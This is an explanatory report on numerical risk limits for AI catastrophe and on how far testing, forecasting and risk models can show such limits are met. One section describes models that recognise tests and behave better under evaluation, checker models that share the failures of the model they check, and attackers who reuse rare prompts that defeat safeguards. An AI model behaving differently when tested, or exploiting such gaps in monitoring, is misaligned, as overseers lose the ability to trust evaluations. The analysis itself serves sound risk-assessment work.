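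The starting point can be HSE's limit for major industrial sites, which is a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of killing 50 or more people. The table extends this limit to larger disasters, using the death tolls Russell gave Gilman for Chernobyl and COVID.

| Deaths | Permitted annual chance if $a=1$ | If $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 4,000 (Chernobyl) | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 32 million |
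| 20 million (COVID) | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 800 trillion |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 quintillion |

With $a=1$, the limit for extinction is 8,000 times stricter than Russell's. Russell's limit, an annual chance of 1 in 100 million of killing 8 billion people, amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people amounts to an average of one death per century. Russell's limit therefore permits far more expected deaths than Britain allows from 50-death accidents at a single chemical works, even though it looks very cautious.

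The last column describes an event that should not happen over a period billions of times the age of the universe. HSE designed its limit for sites that might kill dozens or hundreds of people, and the final row applies it to an event 160 million times larger. No regulator has experience that could show whether the curve still makes sense at that scale. Holding a technology used worldwide to a limit meant for a single site is also questionable, because the benefits of AI could be much larger too.

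The result also depends on the starting figure. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million per year, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Extending these figures to extinction with $a=1$ gives 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 quadrillion per year.

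A curve is more useful for the upper rows of the table. Developers already mention these disasters in their severity thresholds, and they fall within the range for which other industries have set limits. A rule with several points on a curve would also cover catastrophes short of extinction.

### Costs and benefits

Koessler and colleagues found few regulators who had set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. They think AI may require such a comparison anyway, because no other industry offers comparable benefits.

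The basic sum is short. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it to argue for safety research. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than 8 million lives on average. The same reasoning can set a limit. Suppose AI saves a million lives a year through better medicine. The expected deaths equal the lives saved when the annual chance of extinction is

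$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{8{,}000}.$$

This counts only people alive now. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people born each century, extinction would also prevent 80 trillion future lives. Counting them lowers the limit by a factor of 10,000, to about 1 in 80 million, without any change in the facts about AI. A defender of AI could reply that future people would also benefit from better medicine, and counting that benefit would raise the limit again.

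Measuring the benefits in money makes the problem worse. Russell estimated in his 2024 talk that AI able to match human abilities would be worth at least $15 quadrillion. If a regulator values a life at $10 million, the world's population is worth $80 quadrillion, and the benefit would justify a 19% chance of killing everybody. This reasoning is mistaken because economists derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. That value cannot be scaled up to everyone dying, when nobody would be left to enjoy the $15 quadrillion.

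Shipping regulators use a method that avoids putting a price on life directly. They worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Suppose airlines earn $1 trillion a year and 500 people die in crashes, or $2 billion in revenue per death. An AI company with $100 billion in revenue would then be allowed to cause 50 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 160 million chance of extinction. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue misses many of the benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries. Revenue also grows quickly, and it would be odd to let a company endanger more people because it sold more subscriptions.

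The methods together give these limits on the annual chance of extinction:

| Basis | Limit |
|---|---|
| A million lives saved each year, counting only people alive now | 1 in 8,000 |
| The individual risk limit that many regulators share | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% of the risk of accidental death | 1 in 2 million |
| A million lives saved each year, counting future people | 1 in 80 million |
| The same risk as a very large asteroid | 1 in 100 million |
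| Aviation's ratio of deaths to revenue | 1 in 160 million |
| 0.1% of the asteroid risk | 1 in 100 billion |
| HSE's limit for industrial sites, extended with $a=1$ | 1 in 800 billion |

Even without the more extreme curves, the loosest limit is 100 million times the strictest, but the limits are not equally defensible. At 1 in 8,000, AI would expose each member of the public to more risk than the 1 in 10,000 that HSE treats as unacceptable. Any limit looser than 1 in a million would exceed what many regulators allow for one individual, even before considering that all the deaths would come at once. That is a good reason to treat 1 in a million as the loosest limit worth discussing. Russell's figure is 100 times stricter, which is a reasonable allowance for everyone dying together, although these calculations don't support that exact figure over others.

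### What the number covers

A regulator also has to decide whether a limit applies to the total risk or only to the risk a model adds. Suppose terrorists already have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing an engineered pandemic, and a new model would raise it to 1.1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the total risk would prohibit every model, including harmless ones, because the existing risk exceeds it. The same limit on added risk would allow harmless models but prohibit this one, which adds 1 in 10,000.

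Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the risk AI adds where a danger already exists without it. They want regulators to express this added risk as an absolute amount, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The risk of an AI system escaping human control does not exist without AI, so the added risk equals the total risk.

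The regulator must also decide whether a developer answers for what other people do with its model. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. On its own, this test would cover a vast number of events to which a model contributed slightly. Koessler and colleagues suggest one possible boundary, which is to count attacks by malicious users but not harm to workers displaced by AI.

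A limit that left out misuse would be much easier to meet, and the NRC left sabotage out of its own goals. But such a limit would omit the more immediate risk. Russell told AFP, in an article carried by Prothom Alo, that he considers human misuse a greater danger than loss of control for the next year or two.

The period a rule covers matters for the same reason. A rule might count only harm within 12 months of a model's release, which suits a company's yearly planning. Terrorists could need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a model could comply with the rule and still help them carry out an attack in the third year.

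### Dividing a worldwide budget

Extinction would affect everyone whichever company caused it, so it is natural to set a single limit on its probability for the whole world. If governments agreed on 1 in 100 million per year, six developers with equal shares would each be allowed 1 in 600 million. If each ran five models, the limit per model would be 1 in 3 billion. Dividing that equally between biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would leave 1 in 9 billion for each.

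American rocket-launch rules show why the last step may be unwise. Regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They now apply a single limit of 100 in a million to all three together, close to the old total of 90. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from toxic gas and 10 in a million from each of the others would have failed the old rule but passes the new one, because its total is only 80 in a million. The single limit lets the operator reduce whichever danger is cheapest to reduce. For AI, however, a single total would mix estimates of very different quality, and a guess about loss of control could outweigh a better estimate of cyber risk.

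Sharing the budget among companies raises harder problems. Equal shares would give a start-up with one weak model the same allowance as OpenAI. Shares based on revenue or computing power would favour the largest companies. A seventh developer could enter only if the other six gave up part of their shares.

Developers might also ask for a larger share because their models do more good. A company whose model designs cancer drugs has a better claim than one whose model generates advertising videos, but almost every frontier model does both, and the people who gain may not be the ones at risk. Regulators could avoid arguing about this at every release by counting the benefits once, when they set the worldwide limit.

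An argument based on a rival's conduct is more dangerous, and several companies have already written one into their frameworks. Suppose two companies have models that would enable the same attack, and releasing either one creates a 1% annual chance of catastrophe. Each can say that the other will release its model anyway, so its own release adds almost no risk. Both then comply with a strict limit on added risk while the public faces the full 1%.

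The argument is sometimes legitimate. Anthropic has defended dropping its pledge to pause on the grounds that less cautious rivals would dominate if it stopped alone. That could be true, and a regulator with power over only some of the companies has to take it seriously, but one with power over all of them can remove the problem by comparing each release with a world in which no competitor releases an equally dangerous model.

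### Can anyone accept a chance of extinction?

Some critics reject every number above zero because they think writing one into law gives a company permission to risk everyone's life. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states this position in its title. Russell has proposed a number himself, but *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies take this risk with every human being.

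The objection is stronger for extinction than for a nuclear accident. A national regulator gets its authority from its own legislature, but most of the people who would die live in other countries, and future generations have no vote. If the people who bear a risk should have the final say, as HSE holds, everyone in the world would have to be asked.

Proponents of numerical targets reply that refusing to name a number does not eliminate the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies cannot train or release a model without accepting some risk, and that they already decide how much to accept without stating it. A duty of reasonable care allows whatever danger remains after the precautions, and California's law allows whatever risk a developer's framework permits. Even a complete ban leaves some chance that somebody will build a dangerous system in secret.

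This reply shows that setting a number isn't uniquely objectionable, but a particular number could still be unacceptable. A limit of 1 in 8,000 per year would allow a more than 1% chance of extinction over a century, while a limit of 1 in 100 million per year would allow a chance of one in a million. Someone who objects to both limits on principle may still care a great deal about which becomes law.

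Koessler and colleagues consider regulators more legitimate than companies to choose the number, and note that the NRC consulted the public on its safety goals. An agency in one country could not claim the consent of everyone exposed to a global risk, so a treaty would have more legitimacy than a national rule. Until governments agree on a treaty, each developer that releases a model decides how much risk to accept on behalf of people who had no say.

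## Can testing show that a catastrophe is improbable enough?

Testing can show that an AI model is too dangerous to release, but it can't show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100 million per year. To support that figure from test results alone, a developer would need hundreds of millions of years of operation without a catastrophe. Software engineers met the same problem in aircraft and nuclear plants, and by 1993 had worked out how little tests without failures can prove. The problem is worse for AI because the statistics rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI models.

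### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent trials without failing. Its failure rate might be zero, or it might be a little higher and the testers were lucky. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing every trial is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians usually reject any value of $p$ that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't reject is given by

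$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To make the same claim with 99% confidence, the tester needs about 460 trials without a failure.

| Claim | Failure-free experience needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 per use | 3,000 uses |
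| Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Below 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| Below 1 in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which would be too few to show that they meet the American benchmark for core damage even if no core had ever melted. An airline fleet that flies ten million hours a year would need 300 years to support the one-in-a-billion figure.

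Running many copies of an AI model at once does not shorten the time needed to test the last claim in the table. If a developer deploys a million copies and the limit covers all of them together, the limit allows each copy only one catastrophe per 100 trillion years. The developer would need 300 trillion copy-years of evidence, and a million copies would take 300 million years to produce it. Testing would go faster only if the developer ran far more copies in tests than the public used.

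### The 1993 results

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after watching a program run without failure. Their observer begins with almost no idea of the failure rate. If the program has already run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

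A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 hours is 1 in 11, and for another million, about 1 in 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the program must first be observed running for a billion hours without failure.

Other evidence can improve these odds, but it has to be very strong. Someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000, must start out believing the odds are about even, because the test will add almost nothing.

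Littlewood and Strigini also considered how far people should trust a development method that has always worked. If people have no prior idea of how often the method succeeds, and it has succeeded in all $n$ attempts so far, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a company that has released ten AI models without a catastrophe, the formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh causes one. This shows how little ten safe releases prove by themselves, but it is not a believable estimate of the danger, because people know more about AI models than the formula assumes. The formula also treats every release as alike, whereas a new model can often do things the previous one could not.

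Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight-control program that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years to see such a program fail once, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies in parallel.

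Butler and Finelli then asked whether finding and fixing bugs could reach the target sooner. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Software testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. AI developers should expect the same pattern from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and the developer then trains the model to avoid it. A sharp fall in the number of problems found each week may mean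 only that testers have already found the easy ones.

### Prior evidence and the claim for Sizewell B

An assessor usually knows something about a program before testing it, such as who wrote it and how simple it is. Standard Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results, but they require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can do honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that no other set of beliefs consistent with that evidence would give lower confidence in the result.

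For example, suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% confident that a simple program has no faults at all, and they want to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable assumption is that a faulty version would fail at a rate just above the limit, where tests are least likely to expose it. Such a version has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If the program passes them all, the engineers' confidence that it meets the limit becomes

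$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.37} \approx 96\%.$$

Without the prior evidence, reaching 95% confidence would have taken about 30,000 tests. But if the limit were 1 in a billion, the same 10,000 tests would raise confidence only from 90% to 90.0001%.

One failure proves that the program has a fault, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that for some targets no amount of later failure-free running can restore the required confidence. Frontier developers can't start from a belief that their models are faultless, because users have already obtained harmful replies from them.

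*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence. A clean run might mean that the system is reliable, but it might also mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy case, as 10,000 rewordings of one question about explosives could.

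Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station made a much more modest claim for the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the engineers ran the final version through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that it would fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 real ones. The formula gives almost the same limit, since 4.6 divided by 5,000 is a little under 1 in 1,000.

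Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the protection system as a whole needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. The software tests could justify only part of that. British nuclear guidance did not accept a claim better than 1 in 10,000 for any safety-critical software, so a designer who needed more had to add a separate form of protection. A back-up that fails once in 10,000 emergencies would bring the combined figure to 1 in 10 million, provided the software and the back-up do not fail for the same reason.

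The tests at Sizewell B were informative because the software had an unusually simple job. Engineers could list the kinds of emergency, such as a failed pump or a loss of coolant, and estimate how often each would occur. The software started from the same state every time, so one test did not affect the next. The right response was to shut down the reactor, so a failure was easy to recognise. If the software had failed a test, the engineers would have corrected it and restarted the testing from zero.

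Littlewood and Strigini deny that any fixed limit applies to all software. Computers are now fast enough to run some programs through enormous numbers of tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test system for a control program that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. On 32 cores, the 4.61 million tests needed to support a failure rate of 1 in a million with 99% confidence would take less than eight minutes. For a claim about failures per hour of continuous running, the tests would take 4.61 million hours, or more than 500 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that when tests are quick, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment itself is correct.

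### What testing can measure in an AI model

Harmful replies from a chatbot are much easier to count than catastrophes. Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations that resemble real use, and experts find no reply that would seriously help somebody build a weapon. With 95% confidence, such replies occur in fewer than 3 in a million conversations. If the public holds 10 billion conversations with the model each year, the number of harmful replies could still be as high as

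$$\frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 10{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000 \text{ per year.}$$

To show that the model would give fewer than one harmful reply a year on average, the developer would need 30 billion test conversations, three times as many as the public holds in a year. The ratio is the same at any volume, so a developer would always need more test conversations than its users hold in a year.

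Most of those 30,000 replies would probably do no harm, because the person asking had no laboratory or no intention of using the answer. To keep the annual chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100 million, each reply would need less than a 1 in 3 trillion chance of leading to one. The developer can't measure that chance by testing the model in conversation, because it depends on what people do afterwards, and would have to take it from a risk model or expert judgement.

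Tests are much better at exposing a bad model than at showing that a catastrophe is improbable enough. If a model gives a harmful reply in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, 3,000 test conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one such reply. A regulator could reject a model on that evidence without knowing the probability of catastrophe.

A failure rate can look low because of the unit used to measure it. Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that the best image-recognition systems of the time made more than one error in every 100 images. A system that processes ten images per second would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to make fewer than one error per 1,000 hours, and that error rate would still be a million times higher than aviation's strictest standard allows. Similarly, a low failure rate per conversation can still mean many failures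 when a system has a large number of conversations.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A tester can sometimes estimate how likely a harmful reply is before the model produces one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a tester with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular reply even if it is one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to forecast behaviour that does not appear in a small test.

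The researchers first estimate how likely each question in a sample is to produce the harmful output. Most questions have a tiny probability, but a few have a much larger one. The researchers fit a curve to the largest probabilities and extend it to predict how high they would be in a bigger sample. Suppose the worst of 10 questions has a 1 in a million chance of producing the output, the worst of 100 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The worst of 10,000 should then have a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods higher than any on record.

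In one experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how often users would ask a question with a high chance of producing harmful information about each of 19 substances. For each substance, they drew 1,000 random test sets of between 100 and 1,000 questions and made forecasts from each set, trying several definitions of "high" from 10% to 90%. The forecasts worked well in every setting, even when the test set contained no such question. Complete harmful answers were usually too improbable to measure well, so the researchers instead measured the chance that the model would produce revealing keywords.

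The forecast depended heavily on the shape of the curve. A common alternative, the log-normal distribution, moderately underestimated how dangerous the worst questions would be, and so severely underestimated how often dangerous questions would occur. Nobody can check which curve is right at a frequency of one in a billion without collecting the enormous sample that the forecast was supposed to replace.

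A more recent paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), applies the same theory to 309 questions, each written in 25 different ways. The researchers estimated the risk of harm for 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts and used the estimates to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is above some level of danger, for example, the chance that 5,000 new prompts include at least one is

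$$1 - 0.999^{5{,}000} \approx 99\%.$$

The forecasts were reliable at several levels of harm, but the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first. A developer may need to forecast from thousands of tests to billions of conversations. Forecasting would also have been easier if different wordings of the same question appeared in both groups.

This work is the best reason to think that testing can go beyond the $3/n$ bound, and developers could use it now to compare models or detect a weakening safeguard. Researchers still have to decide in advance which harmful output to measure, and draw test questions from the same source as the real ones.

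### Why the statistics break down for AI

Unlike the engineers at Sizewell B, who could list reactor emergencies, AI developers can't list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, stress that reliability depends on how people use software as well as on the software itself. The same model could be safe in a spelling tutor and dangerous in a chemistry laboratory. Suppose the tests left out a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of those conversations. They alone would produce 10 failures per million conversations overall, more than three times the upper bound the developer calculated from a million clean tests.

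Lohn found that image-recognition systems lose accuracy only gradually as images become less like their training data, which offers some reassurance. But a gradual fall in average accuracy does not rule out a rare and severe failure. Developers and users can also give a model new tools after release, so a mistake that once produced a bad paragraph might then delete a company's records.

Attackers cause a bigger problem because they don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose only one prompt in 10 billion defeats a model's safeguards. A million random tests would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it and send it to others. The safeguards then fail close to 100% of the time for that attacker, whatever the average failure rate was in testing.

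Red-teaming deals with attackers more directly, but it doesn't produce a random sample for calculating a failure rate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, notes that red-teaming's success depends on the testers' skill and creativity, which may not match a real attacker's. An attacker may also combine several models that each passed their own tests. If 50 testers fail to break a model in a month, a regulator learns that the model is hard to break, but not how likely the next 5,000 people are to succeed.

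Developers also change their models often. At Sizewell B, the engineers would have had to restart their 5,000 tests after a correction, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, warn that the effect of a change is much harder to predict in software than in conventional equipment. Retraining an AI model can change behaviour that the developer did not intend to alter. A developer that updates its model every month never has more than a month of evidence about the version in use. It could keep some of the earlier evidence by arguing that the new version is nearly the same, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

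Copies of a model share its faults. If a million copies each fail independently on one day in a million, about one fails on an average day, and people may be able to contain the damage. If a single event, such as a news story that they all read, triggers the fault in every copy, all million fail together once every few thousand years on average. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so the $3/n$ bound can't distinguish between them. Lohn points out that human operators are less exposed to this danger because they differ from one another.

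A second AI model that checks the first one's replies may not solve the problem, because it may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than chance would explain. Suppose an AI model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations, and its checker missed 1 in 1,000 harmful replies in tests. Multiplying the two rates gives one missed reply in 10 million conversations. But if prompts that deceive the model also tend to deceive the checker, the checker might miss half of the harmful replies, and the true rate would be one in 20,000 conversations.

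The testers also need a reliable way to recognise a failure. It is easy to see whether a reactor has shut down, but only a specialist may be able to tell whether a page of laboratory advice would work. No company can have specialists read a million replies, so developers use AI models to grade many of them. If the grader wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000, people have to review 1,000 false alarms. If it overlooks a certain type of dangerous advice, the developer can't learn from a clean result whether the model gives advice of that type.

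Models that recognise tests undermine the statistics most directly. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. A language model could do something similar without being programmed to. In the reasoning they produce before an answer, frontier models sometimes write that they appear to be in a test, and a model could therefore behave better than it would in use.

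Suppose a model recognises a fraction $r$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about real use, so after $n$ clean tests the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 99% of a million tests, the bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no upper bound on how often it fails in real use. The developer must also estimate $r$, which is difficult because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations, but a million tests without a failure would still not show whether the model is safe or has recognised every test.

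## Can risk models and expert judgement supply a credible number?

Testing alone cannot show that a catastrophe is improbable enough, so a developer with a numerical target would have to calculate the probability from a model of how the catastrophe could happen. Analysts can already produce such numbers for AI, but even for one common kind of ransomware attack, the top of the estimated range of damage is about 200 times the bottom. The calculations also leave out any danger that nobody thought to include. Developers can use risk models to find their weakest safeguards, but not yet to show that an AI model meets a limit anywhere near 1 in 100 million per year.

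### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment usually begins with an event tree. An analyst starts with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe in a reactor, and adds a branch for each thing that might go right or wrong next, including whether the pumps start and whether the containment holds. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence, and adding up all the paths that end in a badly damaged core gives the core damage frequency.

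If a whole system has failed too rarely for analysts to measure its failure rate, they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. They can then use records from many plants of how often single pumps, valves and generators fail to estimate how often an entire cooling system would, even if nobody has seen one fail.

Analysts can apply the same method to AI misuse. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the annual chance that terrorists will kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon its model helped them build. The probabilities below are invented, but the last column describes the kind of evidence an analyst would have.

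| Step | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A group seriously attempts such an attack this year | 1 in 10 | A few historical cases |
| The group uses this developer's model | 1 in 4 | Mostly opinion |
| It gets past the safeguards | 1 in 5 | Red-teaming results |
| The model's help turns a failing project into a working weapon | 1 in 50 | Some trials with novices, otherwise opinion |
| The weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 1 in 10 | Disease models and opinion |

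$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \text{ per year}$$

The developer knows most about its own safeguards, because it can pay people to attack them, and much less about terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s, but a handful of such cases provides little evidence of how often groups will try once they have AI to help them.

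Suppose each of the five inputs could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the result will be uncertain by a factor of about $3^{\sqrt{5}}$, or 12, in either direction. The annual risk could then range from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,500. But the errors may have a common cause. An analyst who wrongly thinks terrorists are incompetent will underestimate all five inputs, and if each is three times too low, the true risk is 243 times higher than the estimate, or about 1 in 400.

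Multiplying averages can also mislead when the steps are related. Suppose one group in five is skilled. Skilled groups always get past the safeguards and have a 1 in 10 chance of making the weapon, while the others never manage either. Across all groups, the average chance of getting past the safeguards is 1 in 5 and the average chance of making the weapon is 1 in 50, which multiply to 1 in 250. The true chance of a group doing both is 1 in 50, five times higher, because only the skilled groups can do either. An analyst therefore has to estimate each step for the groups that completed the previous one, and those groups are even harder to study than terrorists in general.

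### How well the method worked for reactors

People set targets for reactor accidents before anyone could calculate the risk. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, according to the NRC history. Two years later the Reactor Safety Study, led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, applied event trees and fault trees to two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

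A panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC and reported in 1978. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that their margins of error were "greatly understated". Data on many failures were thin, and Rasmussen's team had no good way to quantify human behaviour or single causes that disable several systems at once. The panel still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

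The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. The study was right about the kind of accident to worry about, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

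The accident record now provides a rough check on that total. At 1 in 20,000, about one core should have melted in the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. The observed rate depends on what is counted:

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors whose cores melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
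| Those reactors, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |

If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more independent accidents would be 8%, so three would be unlucky but believable. The chance of five or more would be 0.4%, so five would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. But the three Fukushima reactors did not fail independently, because one tsunami cut off the power they needed for cooling. Counting accidents is therefore the fairer statistical test, though counting reactors gives a better idea of how many cores are likely to melt and shows what an analyst can miss by assessing each reactor separately.

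The comparison is also imperfect because Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. In the United States alone, one core has melted in about 5,000 reactor-years. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies a 22% chance of at least one melt over that many reactor-years, so the American record is consistent with it.

The worldwide rates are about three to eight times the estimate. That is quite good for the first attempt at a very difficult calculation, but an error of that size could decide whether a plant meets a limit. For example, a plant with a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 would meet the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but it would fail if the true frequency were three times as high.

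The record is much less informative about disasters that kill many people. The study estimated that 100 reactors had about a 1 in a million annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people soon afterwards. Experience so far is equivalent to running 100 reactors for 200 years, far too short a time to test that figure. A limit on AI catastrophes would depend on the same kind of estimate, and AI analysts have nothing like the core melt record for checking even part of the calculation.

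### What the method is good for

Before Three Mile Island, American nuclear regulators used probabilities only for a few special hazards, such as floods, tornadoes and aircraft. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use. By the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its policy on probabilistic risk assessment in the Federal Register (1995), it had used the method to help write rules on station blackout, in which a plant loses its main and back-up alternating-current power, and on failures of the emergency shutdown system. Plant operators used it to look for weaknesses in their designs, and inspectors used it to help decide where to spend their time.

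These uses depend less on an accurate total. Suppose an assessment attributes ten times as much risk to power failures as to burst pipes. If both figures are five times too low, power failures are still the bigger problem, and the operator should improve its back-up generators first. The ranking goes wrong only if the errors are much larger for one hazard than for the other. That is a serious concern for AI, where estimates of cyberattacks may be based on some data and estimates of loss of control on almost none.

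The NRC also refused to let the calculations replace defence in depth. It would consider calculated risks when judging how serious a violation was, but would not grade violations by them. One organisation commenting on the draft policy complained that people were using the method widely without consistent standards. Another thought the policy favoured using the method to remove regulations. AI developers would have a similar incentive to cite a low estimate when arguing for weaker safeguards and to treat a high one as too uncertain to act on.

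### Counting ransomware gangs

Cybercrime should be one of the easier AI risks to model, because attacks are common and insurers, police forces and security companies keep records of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attempt.

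The researchers first estimated these quantities for attackers without useful AI. They then asked experts how the quantities would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks in two cybersecurity tests. Finally, they used a computer to draw random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and calculate a range for the total damage.

The most detailed example concerns skilled gangs of about ten people who break into small companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the researchers' best estimates give

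$$10 \text{ gangs} \times 200 \text{ attempts} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million per year.}$$

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Counts of criminal groups, narrowed by assumptions |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judgements about working time and known successes |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Set separately for each step | Judgement, with some survey data |
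| Damage from each success | $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery costs alone | Surveys of victims |

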